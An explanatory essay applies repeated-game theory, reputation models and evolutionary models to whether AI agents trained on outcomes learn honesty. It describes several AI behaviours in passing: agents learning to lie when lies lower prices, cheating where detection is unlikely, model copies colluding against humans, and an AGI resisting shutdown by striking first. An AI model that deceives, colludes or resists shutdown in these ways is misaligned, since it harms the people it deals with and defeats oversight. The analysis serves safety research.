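# Whether honesty and cooperation pay for AI agents in repeated and multi-agent settings

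## The argument that honesty and cooperation pay

AI safety researchers disagree about whether training and competition reward honesty and cooperation in AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for someone, such as buying goods or negotiating contracts. Many fear that an agent judged only by its results will learn to lie and cheat. Others argue from game theory and evolutionary biology that an agent that deals repeatedly with the same parties does better by being honest and cooperative, because those parties remember what it did and tell others.

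Suppose an agent buys parts for a small manufacturer. Today it can get a discount from a supplier by inventing a lower quote from a rival firm. But the manufacturer will need that supplier again next month, perhaps at short notice, and by then the supplier may have found out about the lie. If only the money saved matters, the agent should lie when considering today's order alone, but over a year of orders the answer depends on what the supplier learns and what it can do in response.

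Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the result, here the price of the parts. If attempts with an invented quote end in lower prices, training makes invented quotes more frequent, whether or not anyone intends it.

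Cano (2026), in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, argues that training on human feedback shapes what a system does but leaves its underlying objective unconstrained. On Cano's account, a reward-maximising system will therefore favour deception wherever it is at least as likely to earn a high reward as behaviour that reflects the objective. This does not quite follow, because the system gains nothing from deception if both are equally likely to earn that reward. Deception has to score better, and the optimists dispute that it does.

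### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of such a choice. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For both the buyer and the supplier, cooperating means dealing honestly and defecting means cheating. The supplier can cheat by misstating the quality of its parts.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
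|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3 each | buyer 0, supplier 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | buyer 5, supplier 0 | 1 each |

If the supplier is honest, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by dealing fairly. If the supplier cheats, the buyer gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by staying honest. So the buyer does better by cheating whatever the supplier does. If the supplier reasons the same way, both cheat and get 1 each instead of 3. Game theorists label the payoffs T (5, for cheating a cooperator), R (3, when both cooperate), P (1, when both defect) and S (0, for being cheated), and any numbers in that descending order make a prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Mutual defection is its only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching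 alone.

A repeated game is the same game played many times by players who can react to what happened before. Suppose the supplier deals honestly until the buyer cheats, and cheats in every month after that. A buyer who cheats from the start collects 5 in the first month and 1 in each later one, while an honest buyer collects 3 every month. The cheating buyer is ahead after one month, level after two and behind from the third month on. Whether the later loss outweighs the early gain depends on how much the later months count. But constant cheating by both sides is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because if each side expects the other to cheat every month regardless, neither gains by being the only honest one.

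### The premises

Written out in full, the argument that honesty and cooperation pay runs as follows.

1. Agents meet again. The buyer will go on dealing with this supplier, or with firms that talk to it.
2. Conduct is observable. Those parties find out about lies and broken agreements often enough, and remember them.
3. Others can punish or leave. A cheated supplier can raise its price or refuse the next order.
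4. The agent weighs the future. Next month's losses count against today's gain.
5. Training or deliberation registers all this. Either the reward includes the later losses, or the agent foresees them when it decides.
6. Therefore honest, cooperative conduct earns more than lying and cheating.

The argument also assumes that training accounts for the later consequences of lying. A supplier may well drop a buyer that lies, but if the developer scores each attempt when the order goes through, the reward doesn't reflect that loss, and training still teaches the buyer to lie. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI development leaves out such consequences. Developers train models on fixed collections of text, then against a frozen reward model (a second model that stands in for human judges), and then tune them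 to fixed tests. None of these changes in response to what the system does. They therefore reject the expectation that more capable systems will eventually become cooperative.

Their opening example, set in 2027, also raises a problem for the premise about punishment, because punishment can make honesty worthwhile only if it falls on the cheater. Three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand, until hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Other parties do react to the bad conduct, but their reaction harms all diners alike. As far as the example shows, if one reservation system alone stopped making phantom bookings, it would only lose seats.

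The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), lists conditions close to these premises. Millidge argues that cooperative values evolve where agents remember one another, have reputations, can communicate, and have dealings that leave both sides better off. Millidge also requires roughly equal power, which the premise about punishment takes for granted, since an AI far stronger than everyone else would not need to keep its word. Agents must also be too limited to calculate every case afresh. For Millidge, "Thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb that condenses a great deal of game theory, and an agent able to work out exactly when theft would go unpunished would have less use for it. If that is right, better deliberation helps an agent foresee when a lie will hurt it next month, but also helps it find lies that won't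 hurt it at all.

### What would follow if the premises held

People often conflate three conclusions: that cooperation can be stable, that it is the most profitable policy, and that agents trained under these conditions will have good values.

Stability is the weakest of them, because it means only that there is an equilibrium in which the parties cooperate, and permanent distrust is an equilibrium too. Trivedi and colleagues stress that the same agents with the same incentives can usually settle into several stable arrangements, some much better than others. The existence of a good one is therefore not enough to predict where a given market will end up.

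Whether cooperation is the most profitable policy depends on who else is playing. Against a supplier who cheats every month whatever happens, the best reply is to cheat every month. Millidge's claim that forgiving tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but lets the occasional defection pass, is the optimal strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore too strong. Selective cheating can also pay more than consistent honesty. A buyer that is honest with its regular supplier but lies to a one-off seller who will never find out earns more than a buyer that is honest with both. An outcome reward would push an agent towards this kind of selective cheating.

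Concluding that an agent has good values requires a still larger step, because rewards can make honesty instrumentally favoured, meaning that it is chosen or reinforced because it serves some other goal. In the discussion under Millidge's talk, one commenter distinguishes caring about friendship for its own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful, and points out how readily people drop useful habits. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, but switched after hearing of a better kind and thinking about it briefly. An agent that is honest in order to win future orders might give up honesty just as readily once the orders stop.

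Honesty and cooperation also do not always occur together. Members of a cartel keep their agreements with one another at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit communication, so the algorithms cooperated without making any honest statements. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes AI agents that coordinated against outsiders. Conversely, a buyer that truthfully says it will pay no more than 90 euros, and then walks away, is honest but concedes nothing. So a finding that repeated dealings make agents cooperate does not show that the agents tell the truth or that anyone outside the arrangement benefits.

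### How strongly people believe it

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) defends a conditional version of this argument. It considers conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma by default. If an AGI's goals differ from those of the company that owns it, the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it, the AGI has reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. Threatening the AGI with legal penalties adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising never to shut it down also fails, because people could not credibly commit to keeping the promise as AI grew more capable.

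In their model, giving AGIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would change the payoffs. Courts could enforce a sale, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer, but not a general peace treaty between humans and AIs, because after a breach of the treaty nobody would be left to sue. If both sides expect enough such sales, continued peace becomes worth more to them than victory. The law would thus supply the repeated dealings and the punishment that the premises above call for and that are otherwise missing. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea", and the scheme works only as long as people still have something that AGIs want to buy.

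*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum essay by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, draws on biology and game theory to argue that an AGI whose goals differ from ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. One example is the gelada, a monkey that lets Ethiopian wolves roam near its young. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Such arrangements show that parties with different goals can benefit from peace, even when one could prey on the other's young. But avoiding people and ignoring them are not cooperation, and Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has harmed many rainforest species. The large number of creatures that humans leave alone is therefore poor evidence that the strong benefit from cooperating with the weak.

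The most optimistic writers describe cooperation as an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. The forum essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* applies this idea to superintelligent AI descended from language models. Its author, who says they have no academic credentials and wrote the essay with help from Anthropic's model Claude, argues that complex adaptive systems settle into cooperation and that defection is the pathological exception, like cancer in a body. On this view, an AI that could foresee all the consequences of defecting would see that it was wrecking the systems it depends on.

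The analogy is weak where the argument depends on it, because the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes, whereas a buyer and a supplier share only an interest in the next order. Foresight also does not always favour cooperation, since an agent that sees further ahead can better predict both the damage a lie could do and which lies nobody will catch. To its credit, the essay acknowledges that it would count against the argument if experiments showed more intelligent systems defecting more often when they deal with other agents.

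Millidge holds the milder view that AIs may cooperate better than people do, because they could exchange internal states directly, remember for longer and inspect one another's workings, which would make deception hard. In the discussion, a commenter who appears to be Millidge grants that cooperation may be "a fairly large attractor" but adds that it need not include humans or match the values people think of as good.

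The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more doubtful. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, he distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. In an arms race, every party would prefer smaller arsenals, so a credible agreement could help them all. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may instead face a rival that gains by doing all three and has no reason to make an agreement. The argument from repeated dealings applies directly to the arms race, but it helps the scrupulous agent only where third parties notice and punish the rival's behavior.

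### Whether training among other agents would select for honesty

People evolved in groups whose members met repeatedly, gossiped and held grudges, which may have favoured honesty and cooperation. Training AI agents among other agents might have the same effect. But Richard Ngo's 2021 post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* suggests that deception, manipulation and hunger for power plausibly developed in humans through competition with other humans, so training AIs together could be among the most dangerous ways to build AGI. A commenter replied that honesty arose that way too, and leaned towards optimism.

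Another commenter disagreed, arguing that honesty evolved because groups gained from ways to make commitments believable and lying harmful to the liar. No such pressure, the commenter said, acts on a single agent learning in an effectively static environment of humans, and deceiving humans would almost certainly win out over honesty. The commenter then quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on a gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is the carrier's own or a sibling, there is an even chance that the child also has the gene, so such rescues save five copies for every one lost. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, and for a first cousin the effect is very slight.

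Haldane's arithmetic explains sacrifice for relatives. The argument from repeated dealings does not depend on it, because two unrelated traders with good memories can each find honesty worthwhile. The arithmetic does raise a problem for AI, though, because copies of one model are closer relatives than any siblings. Selection of this kind would favour copies that help each other, but would give them no reason to tell people the truth. The optimist in the exchange recognised this problem and asked whether AIs that evolved to be honest would be honest only with other AIs.

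A forum user called ozb proposes designing the training environment so that honesty is the winning strategy. Agents would depend on a resource that they can obtain only with the help of many others, and there would be plenty for everyone if they cooperated. ozb expects the agents to arrive at a form of tit-for-tat and learn to detect liars. ozb also argues that some would become genuinely altruistic, because altruism is hard to fake. ozb accepts that the agents would also get better at deceiving one another, and that good treatment of fellow agents might not carry over to humans. To address the second problem, ozb would add a special class of agents to represent humans and deduct points from everyone whenever one of these representatives is harmed. The designer would then be rewarding decent treatment of humans directly, rather than relying on the benefits of cooperation to encourage it.

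## Repeated games: when cheating costs more than it gains

In the parts example, a buyer who cheats from the start falls behind an honest one in the third month. That comparison weighted every month equally, but money next year is worth less than money now, and the supplier may close or the buyer may stop making the product. Game theorists account for this with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next month relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 if it comes next month and 2.43 if it comes the month after. If the only reason to discount is that the dealings might end, δ is the chance of another month, and the dealings last 1/(1 − δ) months on average, or ten months when δ = 0.9.

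### The threshold

Suppose, as before, that the supplier is honest until the buyer cheats and then cheats in every later month. An honest buyer receives R each month, for a discounted total of R/(1 − δ). A buyer who cheats now receives T once and P in every month after that, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

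With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A buyer who expects the dealings to last two months or more on average therefore has no reason to cheat. A larger temptation raises the threshold, for example to 0.75 if cheating brings 9 instead of 5. If the supplier is too weak for its retaliation to hurt, P is no lower than R, and no discount factor below 1 is enough to deter cheating.

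Retaliation doesn't have to last forever to deter cheating. If both sides cheat for two months after an offence and then go back to cooperating, honesty does at least as well as cheating when δ + δ² ≥ 1, or when the discount factor δ is about 0.62 or more. One month of retaliation is never enough with these payoffs, because the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 a month later, when it is worth less.

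The relevant discount factor for a trained agent is the one built into its reward, so a developer who scores each order separately effectively sets δ to 0.

### Lies that nobody notices

The threshold of 0.5 applies when the supplier always notices cheating. Suppose it notices each act of cheating only with probability q. It stays honest until it notices one, then cheats every month after that.

Cheating once now gains the buyer T − R. With probability q it also costs R − P in every later month, and that stream of losses is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

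q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

With the payoffs used here, T − R and R − P both equal 2, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). A buyer who plans to cheat every month until caught faces the same threshold.

| Chance of noticing (q) | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays | Average length of dealings this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 months |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 months |
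| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 months |

Late discovery has a similar effect. If the supplier always learns of the cheating, but only after twelve months of it, the threshold is about 0.94.

By the same formula, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.95 gains from any lie with these stakes if the chance of discovery is below about 5.3 percent, and loses if it is above that. More patience lowers the cut-off but never brings it to zero, so a lie that cannot be discovered is profitable at every discount factor. Repeated dealings therefore favour honesty about things the other side can check. An agent that judges well which lies will be discovered has reason to be honest only where a lie would be discovered, which supports Millidge's worry about agents that can work out when theft would go unpunished.

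Patience and good monitoring can partly substitute for each other in far more general games. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* that the players' discounting, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary together limit how strong the incentive to cooperate can be.

### A known last round

So far the contract has had no known last month. Suppose instead that both sides know it ends after exactly twelve months. In the twelfth month neither has future business to protect, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in the eleventh month, when honesty can no longer earn honesty in return, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the tenth month and so on back to the first. Constant cheating is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, even if the contract runs for a thousand months and both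 sides are perfectly patient.

People who play such games in experiments often cooperate for a while anyway. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that this can be rational if one player is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. In their main model, the supplier thinks the buyer is probably an ordinary self-interested player, but that there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the buyer can only play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the supplier's last move.

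If a self-interested buyer with many rounds left cheats a supplier that has just cooperated, it reveals that it is self-interested, because a tit-for-tat buyer would never do that. Backward induction then applies, and both cheat until the end. The buyer therefore gets 5 once, then 1 per round. If the buyer keeps acting like a tit-for-tat player, the supplier has reason to cooperate too. Cooperating gives the supplier a 1 percent chance of earning 3 in nearly every remaining round, and it risks little because it can stop as soon as the buyer cheats. The more rounds remain, the more that chance is worth to both of them, while the buyer's gain from revealing itself stays the same.

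With the payoffs used here, their proof implies that the buyer is certain to imitate tit for tat while more than 602 rounds remain if the doubt is 1 percent, or more than 62 if it is 10 percent. The formula does not include the total length of the game, so the number of rounds in which anyone cheats stays below a fixed limit however long the game is. The true limits are probably much lower. Kreps and colleagues point out that, for one set of payoffs, their formula allows cheating in the last ten rounds even if the opponent is certain to play tit for tat, although cheating should then occur only in the last round.

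The buyer in this model cooperates to hide that it is self-interested. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation survives even when the supplier knows this, provided the buyer is unsure whether the supplier knows. The buyer then keeps cooperating and the supplier pretends to be fooled, because both earn more that way. Cheating starts near the end of the game, when the pretence loses its value.

The kind of doubt also matters. If the only doubt is the supplier's suspicion that the buyer might enjoy mutual cooperation, cheating throughout is again the only equilibrium. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds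 is enough. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### The folk theorem: cooperation is one equilibrium among many

The folk theorem, the central result about repeated games, does not imply that sufficiently patient players will cooperate. The theorem relies on two definitions. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing outcomes of the one-round game. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the parts example, this payoff is 1, because a player facing a constant cheater can always cheat too.

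Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that for any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of two players more than its minimax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, for every discount factor below 1 but close enough to it. Subgame-perfect means that carrying out each threat is in the interest of the player who made it. The players may coordinate using a public random draw. If either player departs from the agreed path, each plays to limit the other's payoff as much as it can for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the path. A player who departs during the punishment restarts it.

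With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which allows the group to reward those who carry out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the theorem fails in a three-player game where everyone always receives the same payoff, because nobody can punish another player without suffering equally.

In the parts example, the theorem covers honest dealing at 3 each, but it also covers payoffs of 1.1 each and very unequal arrangements. Constant cheating, at 1 each, is an equilibrium at every discount factor. For an unequal case, suppose the buyer openly cheats in three months out of every five while the supplier is honest in all five, and both cheat forever if either departs from this pattern. The buyer then averages 4.2 and the supplier 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, neither gains by departing, so this is an equilibrium. Patience, which made honesty worthwhile for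 the buyer earlier, here leads the supplier to accept exploitation because 1.2 is better than 1.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives a general formula for the prisoner's dilemma. Under that formula, one player can average almost 4.33 with these payoffs while the other averages just over 1.

Uncertainty about the other player's type does not narrow the range of possible outcomes much. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game with a known end, an arbitrarily small chance of the right kind of irrational player can support nearly any payoffs that the two-player folk theorem covers. Kreps and colleagues obtained cooperation because they chose tit for tat as the rare type, and another rare type would have produced another outcome. So the folk theorem shows that patient, self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation over the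 alternatives. Any such reason has to come from how players learn, what they expect of one another, or where they start.

### Mistakes, large groups and new names

Real partners also punish people who did nothing wrong. Suppose the supplier notices cheating with probability q and, in any month of honest dealing, wrongly concludes with probability e that the buyer has cheated. Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. With e at 0.02, the first false alarm comes after fifty months on average, if the dealings last that long. This risk makes honesty less valuable from the start, so the same comparison now gives a threshold for δ of 1/(1 + q − 2e) instead of 1/(1 + q). With q at 0.1 and e at 0.02, the threshold is about 0.94. Once e reaches half of q, no amount of patience makes honesty the better choice. Shorter punishments would lose less cooperation to false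 alarms, but they would also deter cheating less.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the two sides see different evidence. If each has only its own noisy impression of the other's actions, the supplier may retaliate for something the buyer does not know it is accused of. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, so players do not need to know exactly how patient anyone is. When the private impressions are independent of one another, the only such equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. Requiring strategies to work across all these discount factors is demanding, and cooperative equilibria designed for a particular discount factor may still exist.

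In large groups, it is hard to work out who cheated. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a group that learns only whether everybody cooperated in each round. If nobody ever slips, this signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because one defector changes it. But if each member has a small independent chance of slipping, somebody in a group of thousands nearly always does. One more defector then rarely changes the signal, so the incentive to cooperate disappears.

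Their general result relates cooperation to the number of members N, the discount rate 1 − δ and the channel capacity C, which measures how much the public signal reveals about what the members did. When (1 − δ)N/C is large, cooperation is impossible, and members act almost as if there were no future. A group twice the size therefore needs roughly twice the information, or members who discount the future half as much, to sustain cooperation. Random audits that publish the conduct of a few members each round do nearly as well as any monitoring system can.

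Punishing everyone for the offences of a few does far worse, because for it to deter anybody, the players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), would have to grow exponentially with the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast collective punishment with Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. The cartel monitors each member's sales, and can impound a violator's syrup and eventually seize the farm. The overbooking restaurants in Trivedi and colleagues' example punished everyone instead.

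A few members who never cooperate can also undermine cooperation in the rest of the group. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies large groups in which members meet at random and some may never cooperate. If members are anonymous, cooperation is impossible under a fairly mild assumption about how the number of these bad members varies. Letting everyone see whom they are dealing with helps little when the group is large relative to the players' patience. Splitting into smaller groups can restore cooperation, but some trade is lost.

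Reputation also depends on cheaters being unable to simply take a new name. Wolitzky reports a result by Friedman and Resnick on platforms where anyone can rejoin under a new identity. An established member's prospects can then never fall below a newcomer's, which limits how severe any punishment can be. If honest members occasionally make mistakes, this limit caps the payoffs from cooperation, however patient everyone is. Platforms can get close to the cap by giving newcomers worse terms until they have a record. If an AI agent can open a new account in seconds, the threat of a bad reputation deters it only as much as the worse terms it would face as a newcomer.

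### When talk is cheap

So far, lies and broken agreements have both counted as cheating. But a lie works only if somebody believes it, so a theory of honesty has to explain why anyone listens. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it at the time. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is cheap talk that tells the other player nothing, because a player who intends to cheat would make the same promise. Cheap-talk games always have a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener is right to ignore them.

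The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed in 1982 that an informed party can credibly share some information if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose the quality of a batch of parts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the supplier knows it. The buyer wants to act on the true figure, but the supplier wants the buyer to act as if quality were 0.1 higher. If the buyer believed exact figures, the supplier would add 0.1 to each, so only a coarser report can be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the supplier truthfully reports only whether quality is below or above 0.3. A supplier with a batch at 0.25 would like the buyer to act on 0.35. Reporting "below" leads the buyer to act on 0.15, and reporting "above" leads it to act on 0.65. The first is closer to 0.35, so the supplier truthfully reports "below". If the supplier's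 bias were 0.25 or more instead of 0.1, no informative report would be credible.

In this model, parties can be honest without the threat of punishment or the prospect of future dealings, but only to the extent that their interests overlap. A supplier with a strong reason to exaggerate needs something else, such as a track record, to be believed.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

*A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) examines when a record of honesty benefits a firm. In the model, a long-lived firm sells to a series of customers, each of whom buys at most once. In each period the firm privately learns whether its costs are low or high, with equal probability, and announces whether it will deliver high or low quality. Customers see the announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past. They don't know whether the firm is an opportunist, which may break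 its word, or an honest type, which chooses its announcements freely but always does what it announced if it can.

Delivering high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when costs are high. A firm known for always delivering high quality would average 0. A firm known for keeping its word would average 0.5, because it could announce high quality only when costs are low, and otherwise announce low quality and make no sale. Honesty has an advantage over a fixed rule of conduct here because an honest firm can adapt to circumstances as long as it says what it will do.

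A reputation for honesty may still earn a firm nothing. The working-paper version, *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), constructs an equilibrium in which customers take any promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist. Both types of firm therefore announce low quality and deliver it, and nobody buys. The firm always keeps its word and earns 0. Customers never learn that they were wrong, because the honest firm never promises high quality.

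This trap disappears if the firm sometimes has no choice about quality. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, and a factory under inspection may not dare to do bad work. Then even an honest firm makes each announcement some of the time, so customers cannot simply dismiss a promise of high quality. Each time the firm keeps its word when customers expected it not to, they must raise their estimate that it is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start to believe its promises. A patient firm therefore earns close to the ideal in every equilibrium. If each quality level is the only one available in 1 percent of periods, the firm is guaranteed 0.46, compared with an ideal of 0.5.

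The 2022 version allows for promises that the firm meant to keep but could not. Lincoln Electric promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses in its foreign operations then made high bonuses hard to pay. The guarantee still holds if the firm nearly always knows, when it makes a promise, what it will be able to do. Surprisingly, the guarantee can weaken if customers see everything the firm has ever announced and done, because there is then an equilibrium in which the firm again earns less than the ideal. The result applies to promises about the firm's own actions, and Fudenberg and colleagues note that a reputation for reporting facts truthfully does not by itself give the same guarantee.

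### When the best reputation is for partial honesty

An adviser that reports facts may do best by lying a limited fraction of the time. One example in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) is a health agency that knows each period whether the risk of infection is high. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency wants people to take them all the time.

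Suppose the risk is high in 25 percent of periods. If the public ignores the agency, it never takes precautions. If the agency always tells the truth, the public takes them 25 percent of the time. If the agency instead warns whenever the risk is high and also in one third of the low-risk periods, it issues warnings half the time, and half of them are true. That is just enough for the public to keep obeying, so the public takes precautions, as the agency wants, in 50 percent of periods, twice as often as with full honesty. The public gains nothing from this advice, because it acts correctly in 75 percent of periods, the same as if it never took precautions. Truthful advice would make it right every time.

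The agency cannot sustain this if the public is certain that it is purely strategic. Each false warning would have to reduce its later payoffs, and in equilibrium those losses cancel the whole gain, so it can do no better than full honesty. But if the public thinks the agency might be of a type that lies at a fixed rate close to one third, a patient agency can get nearly the full 50 percent by maintaining that reputation.

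At moderate levels of trust, the agency lies some of the time. At very high levels, it lies in every low-risk period and the public still believes it, which Mathevet and colleagues call cashing in. As the agency becomes more patient, the range of trust where it cashes in shrinks, and its rate of lying settles near one third across almost all levels of trust. For part of this result, Mathevet and colleagues assume that a better reputation always raises the agency's best possible payoff. They did not prove this, but it held for every combination of settings they computed.

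In this model, the public learns the true risk after every period and can compare it with the agency's warning, so the agency cannot hide its lies. Even certain detection is not enough to make a patient agency honest here. A false warning damages the agency's reputation only to the extent that a trusted adviser would have been less likely to give one, and the public keeps listening as long as warnings are right often enough.

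Mathevet and colleagues also review older models in which reputation works against honesty. In Sobel's 1985 model, an adviser with hostile aims builds a reputation as a friend, then deceives the listener when it stands to gain the most. In Stephen Morris's 2001 model, an adviser who shares the listener's interests tries so hard to avoid seeming biased that it conveys no information.

### Paying to check

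If lies don't come to light on their own, the listener can check for them. In the parts example, suppose the supplier verifies a random share of the buyer's quotes and retaliates permanently after any false one. To keep the buyer honest, it would need to check a fraction (1 − δ)/δ of them, which is about 5.3 percent at a discount factor of 0.95 and 1 percent at 0.99. But checks cost money, and a supplier that is sure the buyer is honest has no reason to pay for them, even though the buyer would lose its incentive to be honest if the checks stopped.

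*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models this problem with reputations on both sides. The sender may be a type that never deceives, and the receiver may be a type that always checks. Checks are public, but a deception stays hidden unless the receiver checks in that round. The receiver checks when its trust in the sender is low, and the sender deceives only when it thinks the receiver isn't vigilant enough. Checks that find nothing wrong build trust, so the receiver then checks less. More patient parties need fewer checks to sustain honesty, and a limited period of punishment can deter deception as well as ending the relationship does.

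A receiver that checks senders less as it comes to trust them saves money, but it also watches the most trusted senders least. In the model of Mathevet and colleagues, highly trusted senders lie most freely. The receiver could avoid this by committing in advance to a fixed rate of random checks, but it would then have to keep paying for checks that almost never find anything.

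## Evolutionary models: which strategies spread in a population

The folk theorem doesn't determine which of its many equilibria patient players will reach. Evolutionary models address that question by tracking which strategies spread through a population. The players don't need to reason about the future. Each plays a fixed strategy against the others, occasionally compares its earnings with another player's, and may then copy that player's strategy. Biologists interpret the copying as inheritance, while social scientists interpret it as imitation. A developer who keeps the versions of an agent that earn the most and discards the rest creates a similar process.

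In a common version of the copying rule, a player picks another player at random and switches to that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σd)). Here d is how much more the other player earns on average, and σ sets how strongly earnings matter. With σ = 1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more about 73 percent of the time, and someone who earns 1 less about 27 percent of the time. Profitable strategies therefore tend to spread, but in a small population a less profitable one can take over by luck.

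### When helping pays

Suppose firms in one industry can lend each other spare parts. Lending costs the lender 1 and saves the borrower 3. If firms meet at random and never meet again, a firm that never lends borrows as often as the others and avoids the cost of lending. Other firms copy it until nobody lends and everyone earns 0, although each would earn 2 per meeting if all lent. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from this result and describes five mechanisms that can reverse it, each with a condition on the cost c of helping and the benefit b to the recipient.

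Direct reciprocity means treating a partner as that partner has treated you. It can lead to cooperation only if

w > c/b,

where w is the chance that the same two players will meet again. This is the earlier threshold for the discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P), because with these payoffs T − R is c and T − P is b. In the lending example w must be above 1/3, which means that one and a half meetings on average are enough.

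The condition keeps defectors out once tit for tat is common, but it is not enough to start cooperation. When w is 0.9, two tit-for-tat firms earn 20 each over their relationship, while a tit-for-tat firm that meets a defector loses 1. Tit for tat then spreads only if more than about 5.6 percent of firms already play it, and that threshold rises to 50 percent when w is 0.5.

Two of Nowak's other mechanisms require no memory of past conduct. Helping relatives can spread if their relatedness, the chance that they share a gene, exceeds c/b, which generalises Haldane's arithmetic about drowning children. On a network where players deal only with their neighbours, unconditional cooperators can survive in clusters if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours, so the lending firms would need fewer than three neighbours each on average.

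### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat owes its fame to two computer tournaments. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people, mainly experts in game theory, to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the fourteen entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the parts example. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won with the highest average score.

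*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, with 62 entrants who knew the results of the first. This time they did not know how long the matches would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again and won again.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It won on total score, by getting close to 3 points per round with many opponents while the programs that tried to exploit others got stuck in mutual defection. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, returning to cooperation as soon as the opponent does, not trying to beat the opponent, and being simple enough for others to understand.

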